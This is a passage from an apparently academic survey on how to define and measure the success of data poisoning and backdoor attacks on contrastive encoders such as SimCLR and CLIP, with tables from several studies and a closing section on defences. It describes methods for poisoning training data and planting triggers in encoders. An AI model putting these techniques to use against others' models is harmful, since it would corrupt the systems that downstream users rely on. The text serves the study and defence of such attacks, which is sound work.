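If the attack damages the representation itself, accuracy should also fall on tasks other than CIFAR-10. He et al. tested this by fitting new probes on clean data to the encoder behind the 44.9% result. Accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10. When they poisoned ImageNet-100 instead, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2% on ImageNet-100 and from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10. The damage therefore extends beyond one set of classes, although all of these tasks involve recognising the main object in a photograph.

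### What the encoder would have been like otherwise

These results compare an encoder trained on poisoned images with one trained on the same number of clean images. When the attacker poisons only part of the data, the victim also has fewer clean images, which would make the encoder worse even if the poisoned ones were harmless. He and colleagues therefore also trained SimCLR on the clean part of the data alone ("clean part only" in the table).

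| Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Clean part only | Clean part plus images with their own noise | Clean part plus images with class patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 5% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy is 72.2%, which is 19.6 points below the 91.8% for a fully clean dataset. But training on the remaining 10,000 clean images alone gives 78.6%, so 13.2 of those points come from the loss of data and only 6.4 from the poison. With 20% poisoned, the poison doesn't lower accuracy beyond the effect of losing that data.

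The 13.2 points may overstate the effect of losing data. According to these figures, removing the first 5% of images lowers the result by 2.3 points, but removing another 15% lowers it by only 1.6. The run that reached 91.8% may therefore have differed from the others in some other way. This wouldn't affect the 6.4 points, which come from comparing two runs in the table.

Images with class patterns improved the encoder at every share in the table. A victim who removed them from a dataset that was 90% poisoned would have lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 70.6%. The encoder may still learn something from these images. The extra images may also have helped by adding training steps, if He and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data the same.

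The right baseline depends on what the attacker did. If they altered images the victim would have used anyway, the baseline is a fully clean dataset, and the attack caused a drop of 19.6 points. If they added 40,000 poisoned images to a collection of 10,000, the baseline is the original 10,000 images, and the drop was 6.4 points.

Some of Styborski and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison with a clean dataset of the same size. For three of their poisons, including Contrastive Poisoning, the ImageNet-100 version contained only 26,000 images instead of 130,000. Supervised accuracy was 57.5% on Contrastive Poisoning and 77.7% on clean data. On CIFAR-10, where they poisoned the full dataset, the same attack lowered supervised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Most of the 20-point loss on ImageNet-100 therefore probably comes from the missing images.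 CUDA's ImageNet-100 version was full size, so its results don't have this problem.

When all the data are poisoned, there is no clean part left to train on, so the encoder should be compared with an untrained one. He and colleagues don't report an untrained encoder's accuracy. The 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10 is too low a baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves some differences between images that a probe can use. Without the untrained encoder's accuracy, we can't tell whether the encoder at 44.9% learned something useful from the poisoned images, learned nothing, or became worse than before training.

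### When the attacker owns the data

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes indiscriminate poisoning as sabotage. When developers take images from anonymous sources, a malicious contributor can raise the model's overall error rate to make it unusable.

In much of this research, the "attacker" is the owner of the data, and the "victim" is someone who uses it without permission. He et al. mention a company that collected billions of face images without people's consent to build a recognition system. They also consider institutions, such as a hospital with X-ray images, that want to share data while limiting what others can extract from it. A single institution can often poison everything it releases, which makes the assumption of 100% poisoning more realistic. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) treats such methods as "proactive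 protection" and cites a 2024 method for protecting data against multimodal contrastive learning.

An owner and a saboteur need different definitions of success. Let $A(S)$ be the accuracy of a probe after an encoder trains on the images $S$. Let $C$ be the clean images a collector already has, $X$ the owner's images and $X_p$ their poisoned version. The owner wants to make the images worthless to the collector, so success means

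$$A(C \cup X_p) \le A(C).$$

A saboteur who adds images to the dataset needs to bring $A(C \cup X_p)$ clearly below $A(C)$. One who alters images already in the dataset only needs to bring it clearly below $A(C \cup X)$.

In the table's row for 20% poisoned, whether the attack succeeded depends on who poisoned the images and how. When each image has its own noise, $A(C)$ is 87.9% and $A(C \cup X_p)$ is 88.1%. An owner protecting the images has almost succeeded, because the collector gains only 0.2 points from 10,000 images, which could be chance. A saboteur who added the images has failed, because the encoder is no worse than without them. A saboteur who altered existing images has lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points from the 91.8% for clean data.

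A collector can also try several training methods and keep the best model. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that noise designed for supervised training doesn't protect against unsupervised training, and vice versa. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, therefore judge protection by its worst case. In simplified form, they look for the noise that solves

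$$\min_{\delta}\; \max\big\{\mathrm{acc}(h_\delta),\; \mathrm{acc}(z_\delta \circ f_\delta)\big\},$$

where $h_\delta$ is a supervised classifier, $f_\delta$ a contrastive encoder and $z_\delta$ its linear probe, all trained on the protected data. They test four contrastive algorithms and one supervised one, and take the highest accuracy as the result.

By this standard, Contrastive Poisoning with separate noise for each image offers little protection. In Wang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 38.7%, but a supervised classifier trained on the same images reached 94.5%. Their approach designs the noise with a supervised model that trains on strongly altered images, as a contrastive learner would. Their best attack on CIFAR-10 had a worst-case accuracy of 35.5%. On ImageNet-100, another version kept every model they tested at or below 7.5% accuracy. The worst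 case covers only the methods the researchers tried, so a collector with another method might do better.

Protection also weakens quickly when the collector has clean images from elsewhere. With the version that did so well on ImageNet-100, supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.9% when all the images were poisoned, but 75.6% when 5% were clean. With 20% clean, SimCLR reached 79.7%. He and colleagues got 78.6% from the same number of clean images alone, using the same kind of network and a similar training procedure. If the two experiments are comparable, the poison did no harm beyond the loss of clean data. An owner could still be satisfied, because the protected images added only about 1 point of accuracy.

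### Whether the probe sees clean images

Wang and colleagues fit the probe on poisoned images, while He and colleagues fit it on clean ones. This choice can determine whether an attack succeeds. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, adversarial poisoning leaves 48.4% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 81.5% in He and colleagues'.

Other differences between the experiments could contribute, but Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe directly. Contrastive Poisoning did similar damage with both, while a clean probe recovered part of the accuracy lost to adversarial poisoning and to their own attacks. They explain that these attacks move the embeddings of poisoned images away from those of clean images, so a probe trained only on poisoned images places its boundaries wrongly for clean ones. The embeddings of clean images still contain useful information, which a probe trained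 on clean images can use.

Under He and colleagues' definition, such an attack does less harm to the representation than a poisoned probe suggests. Wang and colleagues reply that the owner releases only protected images, so a collector has no clean ones to fit a probe on. This is reasonable when the classes are particular people and the owner controls all the photographs of them. It is less reasonable for common objects such as stop signs, because a collector could photograph and label some. The probe may need only a few images, even though contrastive training needs many.

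CUDA's effect on SimCLR may also depend partly on the probe. Styborski and colleagues write that the downstream classifiers misclassify images that lack the poison's pattern, which suggests that their probes were trained on poisoned images.

Wang and colleagues also tried two measures that need neither labels nor a downstream task. They compute the poisoned encoder's alignment loss on clean images and subtract its alignment loss on the poisoned versions. They do the same for uniformity, which is how evenly the embeddings are spread. A large gap means that the encoder has a much lower loss on poisoned images than on clean ones. Across 16 attacks, the correlation with SimCLR's accuracy was −0.82 for the alignment gap and −0.88 for the uniformity gap.

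This comes close to a definition of success that doesn't depend on a later user. However, the correlations mainly reflect the difference between ten attacks that failed (accuracies above 86%) and six that worked (below 49%). Among those six, the correlations are only about −0.6 and −0.2, so the gaps can indicate that an attack works but are a poor way to rank the attacks that do. The accuracies also come from poisoned probes, whose results depend directly on how closely poisoned and clean embeddings agree, so the correlations might be weaker with clean probes.

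### Poisoning the probe instead of the encoder

An attacker can lower a classifier's accuracy without touching the encoder, by poisoning the labelled data for the probe. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, studied this attack on an encoder $f$ that the user trusts and keeps fixed. Their attacker adds a set $P$ of labelled examples to the user's data $D$ and solves

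$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(z^{*} \circ f;\,V), \qquad z^{*} \in \arg\min_{z}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(z \circ f;\,D \cup P),$$

where $V$ is a clean validation set. The task and its classes are known, so this is ordinary poisoning of a linear classifier whose inputs happen to be embeddings.

Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, their strongest attack lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2%, but its images looked like noise and had values about 100 times larger than normal. When they required the images to resemble real ones, accuracy fell only to 87.2%. An attack that first chose harmful embeddings and then searched for realistic images to produce them lowered accuracy further, to 83.4%. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet was more vulnerable to this attack, which lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 71.5%.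 When they removed images with abnormally large values, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

An attacker can lower a probe's accuracy by poisoning either the encoder or the probe's data, and fitting a new probe on clean labels shows which was poisoned. Lu and colleagues' attack leaves the encoder unchanged, so a clean probe would restore the original accuracy. He and colleagues fitted their probes on clean labels after Contrastive Poisoning, and accuracy was still 44.9%. Unlike Lu and colleagues' attack, Contrastive Poisoning can also harm other users of the encoder.

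A trusted encoder also gives considerable protection against noise in the labelled data. Lu and colleagues applied Unlearnable Examples to every labelled image. A network trained from scratch on these images reached only 19.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights of a network initialised from the pretrained encoder gave 68.8%, and training a probe on the fixed encoder gave 82.2%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found the same weakness across more poisons. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 84.1% with clean data, 61.8% with Unlearnable Examples, and 82.7% with a poison designed to work on both supervised and unsupervised learners. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more pretrained layers with random ones, which supports their explanation that the pretrained network already recognises useful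 features and doesn't need the shortcut. The same two poisons worked better on photographs of house numbers, where they reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 37.6% and 41.2% respectively, possibly because ImageNet pretraining is less useful for reading digits.

Li, Xu and colleagues propose a stronger attack, BAIT, which uses one noise pattern for each class. They design the pattern for class $j$ so that adding it to an image of any other class makes a network classify the image as $j$. Each pattern therefore works much like a backdoor trigger, and the network learns to rely on it even though the network was pretrained. On CIFAR-10, BAIT lowered accuracy to 14.4%.

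However, a collector who starts from a pretrained encoder still has it if fine-tuning goes wrong. They can discard the fine-tuned network and fit a probe on the original encoder with some clean labelled images. The attack can't reduce this collector's accuracy below that of the probe, so the most the owner can do is prevent the protected images from improving on it.

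## Success relative to a downstream task

A clean probe measures how much an attack has damaged one user's task. The attack may not affect other users, so a definition of a successful attack on the encoder itself has to specify which tasks the attack must damage.

### One move, two users

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and an encoder trained on clean data maps a photograph of a stop sign to $(1, 0)$. Poisoning moves this embedding to $(0.6, 0.8)$. One user wants to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, and another wants to tell signs from animals. Both represent each class by a direction and choose the class whose direction is most similar to the image's embedding. All the vectors have length one, so the similarity of two vectors is their dot product.

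| Class | Direction | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Speed limit sign | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sign | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Animal | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.6 |

The user who sorts road signs now gets "speed limit", since 0.8 is more than 0.6. The user who separates signs from animals still gets the right answer. The photograph has moved closer to the direction for "sign", although the lead of "sign" over "animal" has shrunk from 1.8 to 1.56. The similarity objective for targeted poisoning has the same value for both users, because it depends only on the embeddings.

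### Which tasks have to suffer

Let $f$ be the encoder that clean training would produce and $f_p$ the poisoned one. A task $T$ consists of a list of classes and a readout, with whatever labelled data the readout needs. Let $Q$ be the inputs that the attacker cares about, which may be one photograph, all images with a trigger, or everything. If $e_T(f)$ is the share of $Q$ that a classifier built on $f$ gets wrong, the damage to the task is

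$$G_T = e_T(f_p) - e_T(f).$$

An attacker who wants the classifier to predict a particular class can measure how often it does so, rather than its error rate, provided that the task includes that class. Given a threshold $\varepsilon > 0$ for damage that matters, we can define success in at least five ways.

| The attack succeeds if it | Condition |
|---|---|
| damages one named task $T_0$ | $G_{T_0} \ge \varepsilon$ |
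| damages some task | $G_T \ge \varepsilon$ for at least one $T$ |
| damages every task that contains the target concept $c$ | $G_T \ge \varepsilon$ for all $T$ with $c$ among their classes |
| does damage on average over a distribution $P$ of tasks | $\mathbb{E}_{T \sim P}\,[G_T] \ge \varepsilon$ |
| changes the relative positions of embeddings | $d(K_f, K_{f_p}) \ge \varepsilon$ |

In the last row, $K_f$ is the table of similarities between the embeddings of a fixed set of inputs, and $d$ is a distance between two such tables.

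An experiment on faces shows how much these definitions can differ. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tampered with trained encoders instead of poisoning the training data. Their trigger is a pair of thickened eyebrows drawn onto a photograph by software, and the attack trains the encoder to place such faces near ten reference faces. They then trained classifiers for race, emotion and age on the altered encoders. The table shows how often each classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for faces with the trigger. The full version of the attack adds one training objective to the simple version.

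| Encoder's pretraining data | Attack | Race | Emotion | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Simple | 99.65% | 97.84% | 99.82% |
| WIKI_CROP | Full | 99.82% | 99.10% | 99.87% |
| FairFace | Simple | 99.58% | 0% | 98.92% |
| FairFace | Full | 99.41% | 97.47% | 99.29% |

On the FairFace encoder, the simple attack succeeds when the downstream task is classifying race or age, but fails when it is classifying emotion. It therefore counts as successful if we require success on at least one task, but not if we require it on all three. Its average over the three tasks is 66%, which doesn't match what a user would see on any of them.

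Despite the result of zero, the trigger probably did affect the emotion classifier, by moving faces into a region that the classifier assigned to some other emotion. The classifier was right about 66% of the time on ordinary faces, so if the trigger had done nothing, some of the faces that showed the target emotion should still have received that label, unless the classifier almost never predicted it. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer might therefore count the attack as a success on all three tasks.

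Chen and colleagues state a more ambitious goal: any downstream classifier should predict a target $t$ for faces with the trigger. Taken literally, this is impossible with a single $t$, because a race classifier can't output an emotion. The target must change with the task, and is presumably the label that the reference faces would receive. If the reference faces differed on the feature being classified, there would be no single target for that task.

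Counting an attack as successful if it damages at least one task is too weak, because we can invent a task that makes almost any change matter. Suppose poisoning moves one image from $u$ to a slightly different point $v$ on the sphere and leaves every other embedding in place. Label each input by the sign of $(v-u)\cdot f(x)$. This draws a boundary halfway between $u$ and $v$, so the moved image ends up on the wrong side. A user with enough labelled images near the boundary would fit a probe that makes this error, however small the move. Nobody wants to sort photographs this way, but to exclude such tasks we again have to name the tasks people do want.

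Requiring damage to every task is too strong, since the user who separates signs from animals has no "speed limit" class for the attacker to exploit. Restricting the requirement to tasks that contain the target concept helps, but the other classes still matter. Suppose the user who sorts road signs adds a "give way" class with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The classifier still labels the clean stop sign correctly, since its similarity is 1 to "stop" and 0.8 to "give way". The moved stop sign has similarities of 0.6 to "stop", 0.8 to "speed limit" and 0.96 to "give way", so the classifier predicts "give way". The attack therefore causes an error other than the one the attacker wanted, even though the task contains both classes in the attacker's plan.

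An attack's average damage can be small even when it does serious harm on one task. If an attack makes every answer wrong on one task in a thousand and does nothing to the rest, its average damage is 0.001. If that task controls a car and the others sort holiday photographs, few people would call the attack a failure. We could give the driving task half the weight in $P$, which raises the average to about 0.5, but then whether the attack counts as successful depends on our choice of weights.

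### Moving every embedding without harming the probe

Judging an attack may require a task, even though it seems simpler to measure how far the embeddings have moved. Suppose a model like CLIP embeds cat pictures and the text "cat" at $(1, 0)$, and dog pictures and the text "dog" at $(0, 1)$. An attacker swaps the two coordinates of every image embedding but leaves the text embeddings alone. Every cat picture now has a similarity of 1 to "dog" and 0 to "cat", and the reverse is true for dog pictures, so zero-shot accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

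A user who trains a linear probe on the swapped embeddings loses nothing. If the old probe gave the coordinates the weights $(w_1, w_2)$, a new one can use $(w_2, w_1)$ and produce the same scores. The same holds for any matrix $Q$ that rotates or reflects the space, because

$$(Qw)^{\top}\big(Qf(x)\big) = w^{\top}f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|Qw\| = \|w\|.$$

The new weights are also no larger than the old ones, so the result holds even if training penalises large weights, as it often does. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make the same point about neural activity, and add that shifting every vector by the same amount doesn't matter either if the readout has an offset. Stretching the space can matter when large weights are penalised. If an attacker divided one coordinate by 1,000, a probe would have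 to multiply its weight on that coordinate by 1,000 to compensate, which the penalty would discourage.

This works only if the user retrains the probe. A probe fitted before the swap would fail as badly as the zero-shot classifier, so the same change could harm a user who updates the encoder in an existing system but not one who builds a new system.

The swap moves each of these image embeddings by about 1.41 without harming a retrained probe, so displacement is not itself a harm. The stop sign in the earlier example moved by only 0.89, yet it is classified as a speed limit sign.

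Two clean training runs produce different embeddings because the contrastive loss does not fix the orientation of the embedding space. If a change in the embeddings were enough to count as success, each clean run would be a successful attack on the other.

### Relative positions and the average task

Comparing similarities between embeddings avoids this problem, since rotations and reflections don't change those similarities. Harvey and colleagues show that several standard comparisons of this kind are equivalent to an average over tasks, so they still involve a choice of tasks.

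They put the embeddings of $M$ inputs into the rows of a matrix, $X$ for one encoder and $Y$ for the other, and shift each column so that its average is zero. A task is a list $z$ with one number per input, for example $+1$ for each stop sign and $-1$ for everything else. For each encoder, they find the linear readout whose output agrees best with $z$, subject to a penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, with penalty strength $b$, the outputs for all inputs are $K_X z$ and $K_Y z$, where

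$$K_X = \frac{1}{bM}\,XX^{\top}, \qquad K_Y = \frac{1}{bM}\,YY^{\top}.$$

Apart from the constant in front, these matrices contain the inner products between the centred embeddings. If we draw $z$ at random so that the numbers for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|K_X z - K_Y z\|^{2} = \|K_X - K_Y\|_F^{2}.$$

The left side is the average difference between the two readouts' answers over all these tasks, and the right side is the distance between the two tables of inner products. So the "average" and "relative positions" definitions agree if we count changed answers instead of errors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, is a rescaled average of the agreement between the readouts, and equals 1 when one set of embeddings is a rotation of the other.

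The tasks in this average are unlike the ways real users label images, however. One way to meet the condition is to decide each input's label by a coin toss, so that two nearly identical photographs of stop signs are as likely to get different labels as the same one. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for other distributions, in which a matrix $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$ describes how the labels of different inputs are correlated, so that images of the same kind of sign could get similar labels, for example. But using this formula requires someone to choose $K_z$, and therefore which tasks to average over.

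The average also hides targeted attacks. Moving one embedding among 10,000 changes 19,998 of the 100 million similarities, or 0.02%, apart from a small effect of the centring. CKA would stay very close to 1, even if that embedding belonged to the stop sign the attacker wanted to disguise.

Harvey and colleagues also define best and worst cases by finding the labellings of a fixed size on which the two readouts agree most and least. The worst case corresponds roughly to damage on some task, and it has the same weakness. If there are more inputs than coordinates, some labelling is unreadable from the first encoder, and the agreement on it is zero. The worst case is then never above zero, even when we compare an encoder with itself.

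Relative positions can also change without harm. Suppose a clean encoder places cats at 0° and dogs at 90°, and another keeps cats at 0° but places dogs at 180°. The similarity between a cat and a dog falls from 0 to −1, but a probe separates the two at least as easily. Conversely, the coordinate swap leaves all the similarities between images the same, but zero-shot classification fails completely. The change appears only if we include the text embeddings in the comparison, so even under this definition, we need to know whether anyone will use the text encoder. The z-score for backdoors also misses this change because it compares images only with other images.

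### Changing the neighbours of a word

Before the attacks on contrastive encoders, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) poisoned word embeddings, another kind of reusable representation, in *Humpty Dumpty* and defined success by relative position. Word embeddings represent words as vectors. Systems such as GloVe learn them from large text collections, placing words near each other if they often occur together, like "polar" and "bear", or in similar contexts, like "terrible" and "horrible". An attacker who adds text to the collection can therefore change a word's neighbours.

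Schuster and colleagues consider two goals. In one, the attacker wants a source word $a$ to rank among the $r$ closest neighbours of a target word $b$, which requires

$$s(v_a, v_b) \ge \rho_r(b),$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the words' embeddings and $\rho_r(b)$ is the similarity a word needs to reach that rank. In the other, the attacker wants to bring $a$ closer to one set of words and push it away from another set. This second goal includes the distance from the word's old meaning, which the similarity objective for images leaves out.

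Both goals make sense without a downstream task, and neither depends on the orientation of the embedding space. Words also give an attacker fixed reference points. The word "iOS" is in every user's dictionary, so it will still be there after somebody retrains the embeddings. Someone attacking an image encoder has no such points and has to collect reference images instead.

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a change in neighbours affects users. They got a résumé search engine to rank a chosen résumé first for queries with terms such as "iOS" or "devops". They also got a translation model to confuse an invented word with an English word of their choice, whatever the target language. The search engine expands a query with the neighbours of its words, so success at changing neighbours is nearly the same as success at the task. The translation model goes through a second stage of training,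 which the attacker doesn't control.

Another of their tests shows a gap in the definitions that count errors. They attacked a system that finds the names of companies and other entities in text, and could make it either miss particular company names or find them more often. A company that wants more attention would prefer the second outcome. But finding a name that is in the text is a correct answer, so the damage under the formula for $G_T$ could be negative even though the attacker succeeded. Here the definition has to use the attacker's preferred answer instead of the error rate.

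A high rank also doesn't guarantee a high similarity. If a word's closest neighbour has a similarity of only 0.3, an attacker can make another word the closest by raising its similarity to 0.31. This is enough for a search engine that always adds the closest word to the query, but perhaps not for a classifier with a boundary between the two words.

### The same task with another readout

Even for a given downstream task, an attack's success can depend on which classifier is used with the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoor sometimes worked on a zero-shot classifier but not on a linear probe, which they fitted on the embeddings of 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. They left the explanation to future work.

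One possible explanation is that the poison ties the trigger to the text in a direction that the probe doesn't use. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, and the third is zero for every image without the trigger. Poisoned captions have moved the text "basketball" to $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, while "dog" is at $(0, 1, 0)$. Clean pictures of basketballs are at $(1, 0, 0)$ and clean pictures of dogs at $(0, 1, 0)$, so the zero-shot classifier gets both right. A dog with the trigger is at $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Its similarity is 0.64 to "basketball" and 0.6 to "dog", so the zero-shot classifier labels it a basketball. But a probe is trained on clean images, where the third coordinate is always zero, and if training penalises large weights, the probe will give this coordinate a weight of zero. It will therefore classify the triggered image as a dog. This would be enough to make the zero-shot classifier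 and the probe disagree, though nobody has shown that it happened in Carlini and Terzis's models.

Carlini and Terzis say that their ultimate goal is to make the model behave incorrectly in one of its two typical uses, as a feature extractor or as a zero-shot classifier. By that standard, a backdoor that works in only one of these uses succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will use the model would want it to work in both.

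Even in zero-shot classification, an attack's success depends on the class descriptions, which the user writes. In the first example, suppose the user had described stop signs with a text whose embedding was $(0.8, 0.6)$. The moved photograph would have a similarity of 0.96 to it and only 0.8 to "speed limit", so the attack would fail. In experiments on poisoned CLIP models, *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) found that the standard templates gave both the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate. Other descriptions, written separately for each class, could lower the success rate considerably, with some loss of accuracy.

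The amount of labelled data matters too. To test their coloured-square backdoor, Saha and colleagues trained linear probes on 1% and on 10% of the labelled images in ImageNet-100. The table shows results for poisoned encoders, averaged over ten target classes.

| Algorithm | Labels for the probe | False positives | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 461 | 50.1% | 42.5% |
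| MoCo v2 | 10% | 606 | 61.6% | 51.0% |
| BYOL | 1% | 1,442 | 61.6% | 38.9% |
| BYOL | 10% | 1,872 | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| MSF | 1% | 830 | 60.1% | 39.6% |
| MSF | 10% | 1,491 | 68.4% | 40.6% |

With more labels, the probes made fewer errors on triggered images, but a larger share of those errors were the ones the attacker wanted. With BYOL, the target class accounted for about 47% of errors on triggered images at 1% of the labels and 63% at 10%. The attack therefore looks stronger when measured by false positives but slightly weaker when measured only by accuracy on triggered images. Comparison with a clean encoder supports the view that it is stronger. Poisoning lowered BYOL's accuracy on triggered images by 14.3 points at 1% of the labels and 26.2 points at 10%, because a clean encoder benefited much more from the extra labels.

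A probe trained on more labelled examples probably recognises the target class better, which also helps the attacker if the encoder has placed triggered images among images of that class. A user who collects more data to improve a classifier could therefore make it easier to attack.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it might weaken a backdoor. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned a masked autoencoder, a non-contrastive model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Poisoning raised the average number of false positives only from 13 to 82. They couldn't tell whether the increase was small because of the fine-tuning or because the method doesn't pull two copies of an image together.

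Fine-tuning doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), the attacker plants one in CLIP's image encoder. On Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of objects, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with zero-shot classification and 98.85% after fine-tuning. It also succeeded 100% of the time with what the paper calls linear probing, although the classifier was a network with two hidden layers. Modifying the encoder lets this attacker control the embeddings of triggered images very precisely, so even quite different classifiers may give those images the same label. Carlini and Terzis's attacker could only add training data, and succeeded 50% of the time with zero-shot classification when 0.01% of the data was poisoned. Many triggered images may have been close to a decision boundary, where a different classifier can easily give them a different label.

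Some users apply encoders to tasks other than classification. Chen, Yin and colleagues also tested their encoder on face retrieval, which ranks the photographs in a gallery by their similarity to a query. They counted a success when the top result, or one of the top five, belonged to the attacker's target group.

| Encoder and query | Target group in first place | Target group in top five |
|---|---|---|
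| Clean encoder, face with trigger | 11.67% | 48.67% |
| Attacked encoder, face with trigger | 55.83% | 93.50% |

The full attack on an encoder pretrained on the same data fooled the race classifier 99.82% of the time. In retrieval, it put the target group first only 56% of the time, though that test also used photographs from another dataset. The top-five rate was 93.50%, close to the classification result, but a clean encoder already reaches 48.67%. The attack added about 44 points by either measure.

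### Clusters without names

In deep contrastive clustering, the model learns embeddings and sorts them into clusters at the same time, so the readout is part of what the attacker poisons. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) define a backdoor as successful if the poisoned model clusters clean images about as well as a clean model does, but performs much worse on images with a trigger. The definition includes no target label, although the researchers use the true classes to score the clusters.

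They use three scores, each with a maximum of 100. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information an image's cluster gives about its class. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how closely the clusters match the classes in which pairs of images they group together, corrected for chance. Clustering accuracy matches each cluster to a class and gives the percentage of images in the right one.

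The table shows their results for STL-10, which has ten classes.

| Share of data poisoned | Images | NMI | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | clean | 70.7 | 63.6 | 78.7 |
| 5% | triggered | 35.1 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 10% | clean | 68.5 | 61.6 | 76.5 |
| 10% | triggered | 43.6 | 17.6 | 10.4 |
| 20% | clean | 68.5 | 61.6 | 74.5 |
| 20% | triggered | 14.4 | 11.2 | 8.4 |

At 10% poisoning, accuracy on triggered images is at about chance level, but the clusters still contain a good deal of information about the classes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some of the grouping survives, but the clusters no longer match the classes.

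The clusters were probably not matched to classes in the way that maximizes accuracy on the triggered images, because two of the three accuracies on those images in the table are below 10%. With ten clusters and ten classes, a random one-to-one matching is right for 10% of images on average, so the best matching can't score lower than that. The matching may have been chosen using the clean images instead.

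If so, part of the damage resembles the coordinate swap. During training, each class had its own trigger, and at test time Zhou and colleagues added the trigger of a different class. If all pictures of ships received the trigger for cats, they could move together into the cat cluster. Someone who had already named the clusters would then get wrong answers, but would notice much less if they named the clusters after the attack. Renaming can't account for all of the damage, because ARI doesn't depend on the names either, and it fell from 61.6 to 17.6, so the groups themselves also got worse.

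Whether an attack preserves performance on clean images can also depend on the metric. On a dataset of 15 dog breeds, 10% poisoning lowered NMI on clean images only from 41.9 to 40.6, but it lowered accuracy from 36.6 to 25.1. A user who monitors accuracy might notice a backdoor that a user who monitors NMI would miss.

### Naming the task in advance

A researcher can reply that these problems go away if the threat model (the description of the attacker's aims and abilities) specifies the task. *BadEncoder* (2021) specifies one downstream dataset and one target class at a time. The target is "truck" for STL10, "stop sign" for GTSRB and "digit zero" for SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Success can then be measured by counting how many triggered images the classifier assigns to that class. By this measure, the attack did well on CLIP, with both zero-shot classifiers and classifiers trained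 on labelled examples.

Success has a definite meaning once we fix the classes, the readout and the inputs, but naming the dataset isn't enough to fix them. "A linear probe on ImageNet-100" describes both BYOL rows in Saha and colleagues' results, yet the share of other classes' images that became false positives was 29% in one and 38% in the other. A complete description has to include the labelled data, the wording of any class descriptions and the performance of a clean encoder on the same inputs.

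Measuring success on a downstream task limits how far the result generalizes. A result for stop signs in GTSRB is evidence about users who do something similar, and we can't assume that it holds for others. When Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the simple attack on the FairFace encoder, it looked almost perfect for race and age but like a complete failure for emotion, so testing only some of these tasks could have been misleading.

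How much the choice of downstream task matters depends on what the attacker knows. The attacker in *BadEncoder* picks a task beforehand, so a test on that task checks the whole claim. Carlini and Terzis's attacker can't see what a later user will do, so a high success rate on the named task is evidence about only one of the tasks that user might choose.

Testing more tasks gives better evidence, especially if the researcher chooses them without knowing how well the attack does on each. Reporting each result separately also helps, because users can then look for the tested task most similar to their own. The attack can still be stronger or weaker against users nobody has thought of yet than in any of these tests.

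## Defending an encoder when the target and the task are unknown

A defender who suspects that a classifier is poisoned can inspect the training labels, the list of classes and the model's predictions. A defender who doesn't know which class the attacker chose can try each one in turn. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of all other classes to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Activation Clustering takes the training images with one label and checks whether the network's internal representations of them split into two groups, one of which may be the poisoned images.

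An encoder has no classes for the defender to test as possible targets, and its training images have no labels to group them by. The defender can add a readout and test the resulting classifier, but this covers only the classes in that readout. If the attacker targeted "truck" and the defender tests a road sign classifier, the test won't include the target. Someone who trains an encoder can at least examine the images, the loss on each image and the arrangement of the embeddings, while someone who downloads a finished encoder has only the vectors it produces.

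### When a defence has worked

For a given task $T$, let $A_T(f)$ be the accuracy on clean images of a classifier built on the encoder $f$, and let $S_T(f)$ be the attack's success rate. If $f_c$ is the encoder that clean training would have produced and $f_d$ is the defended one, we would like

$$S_T(f_d) \approx S_T(f_c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_T(f_d) \approx A_T(f_c).$$

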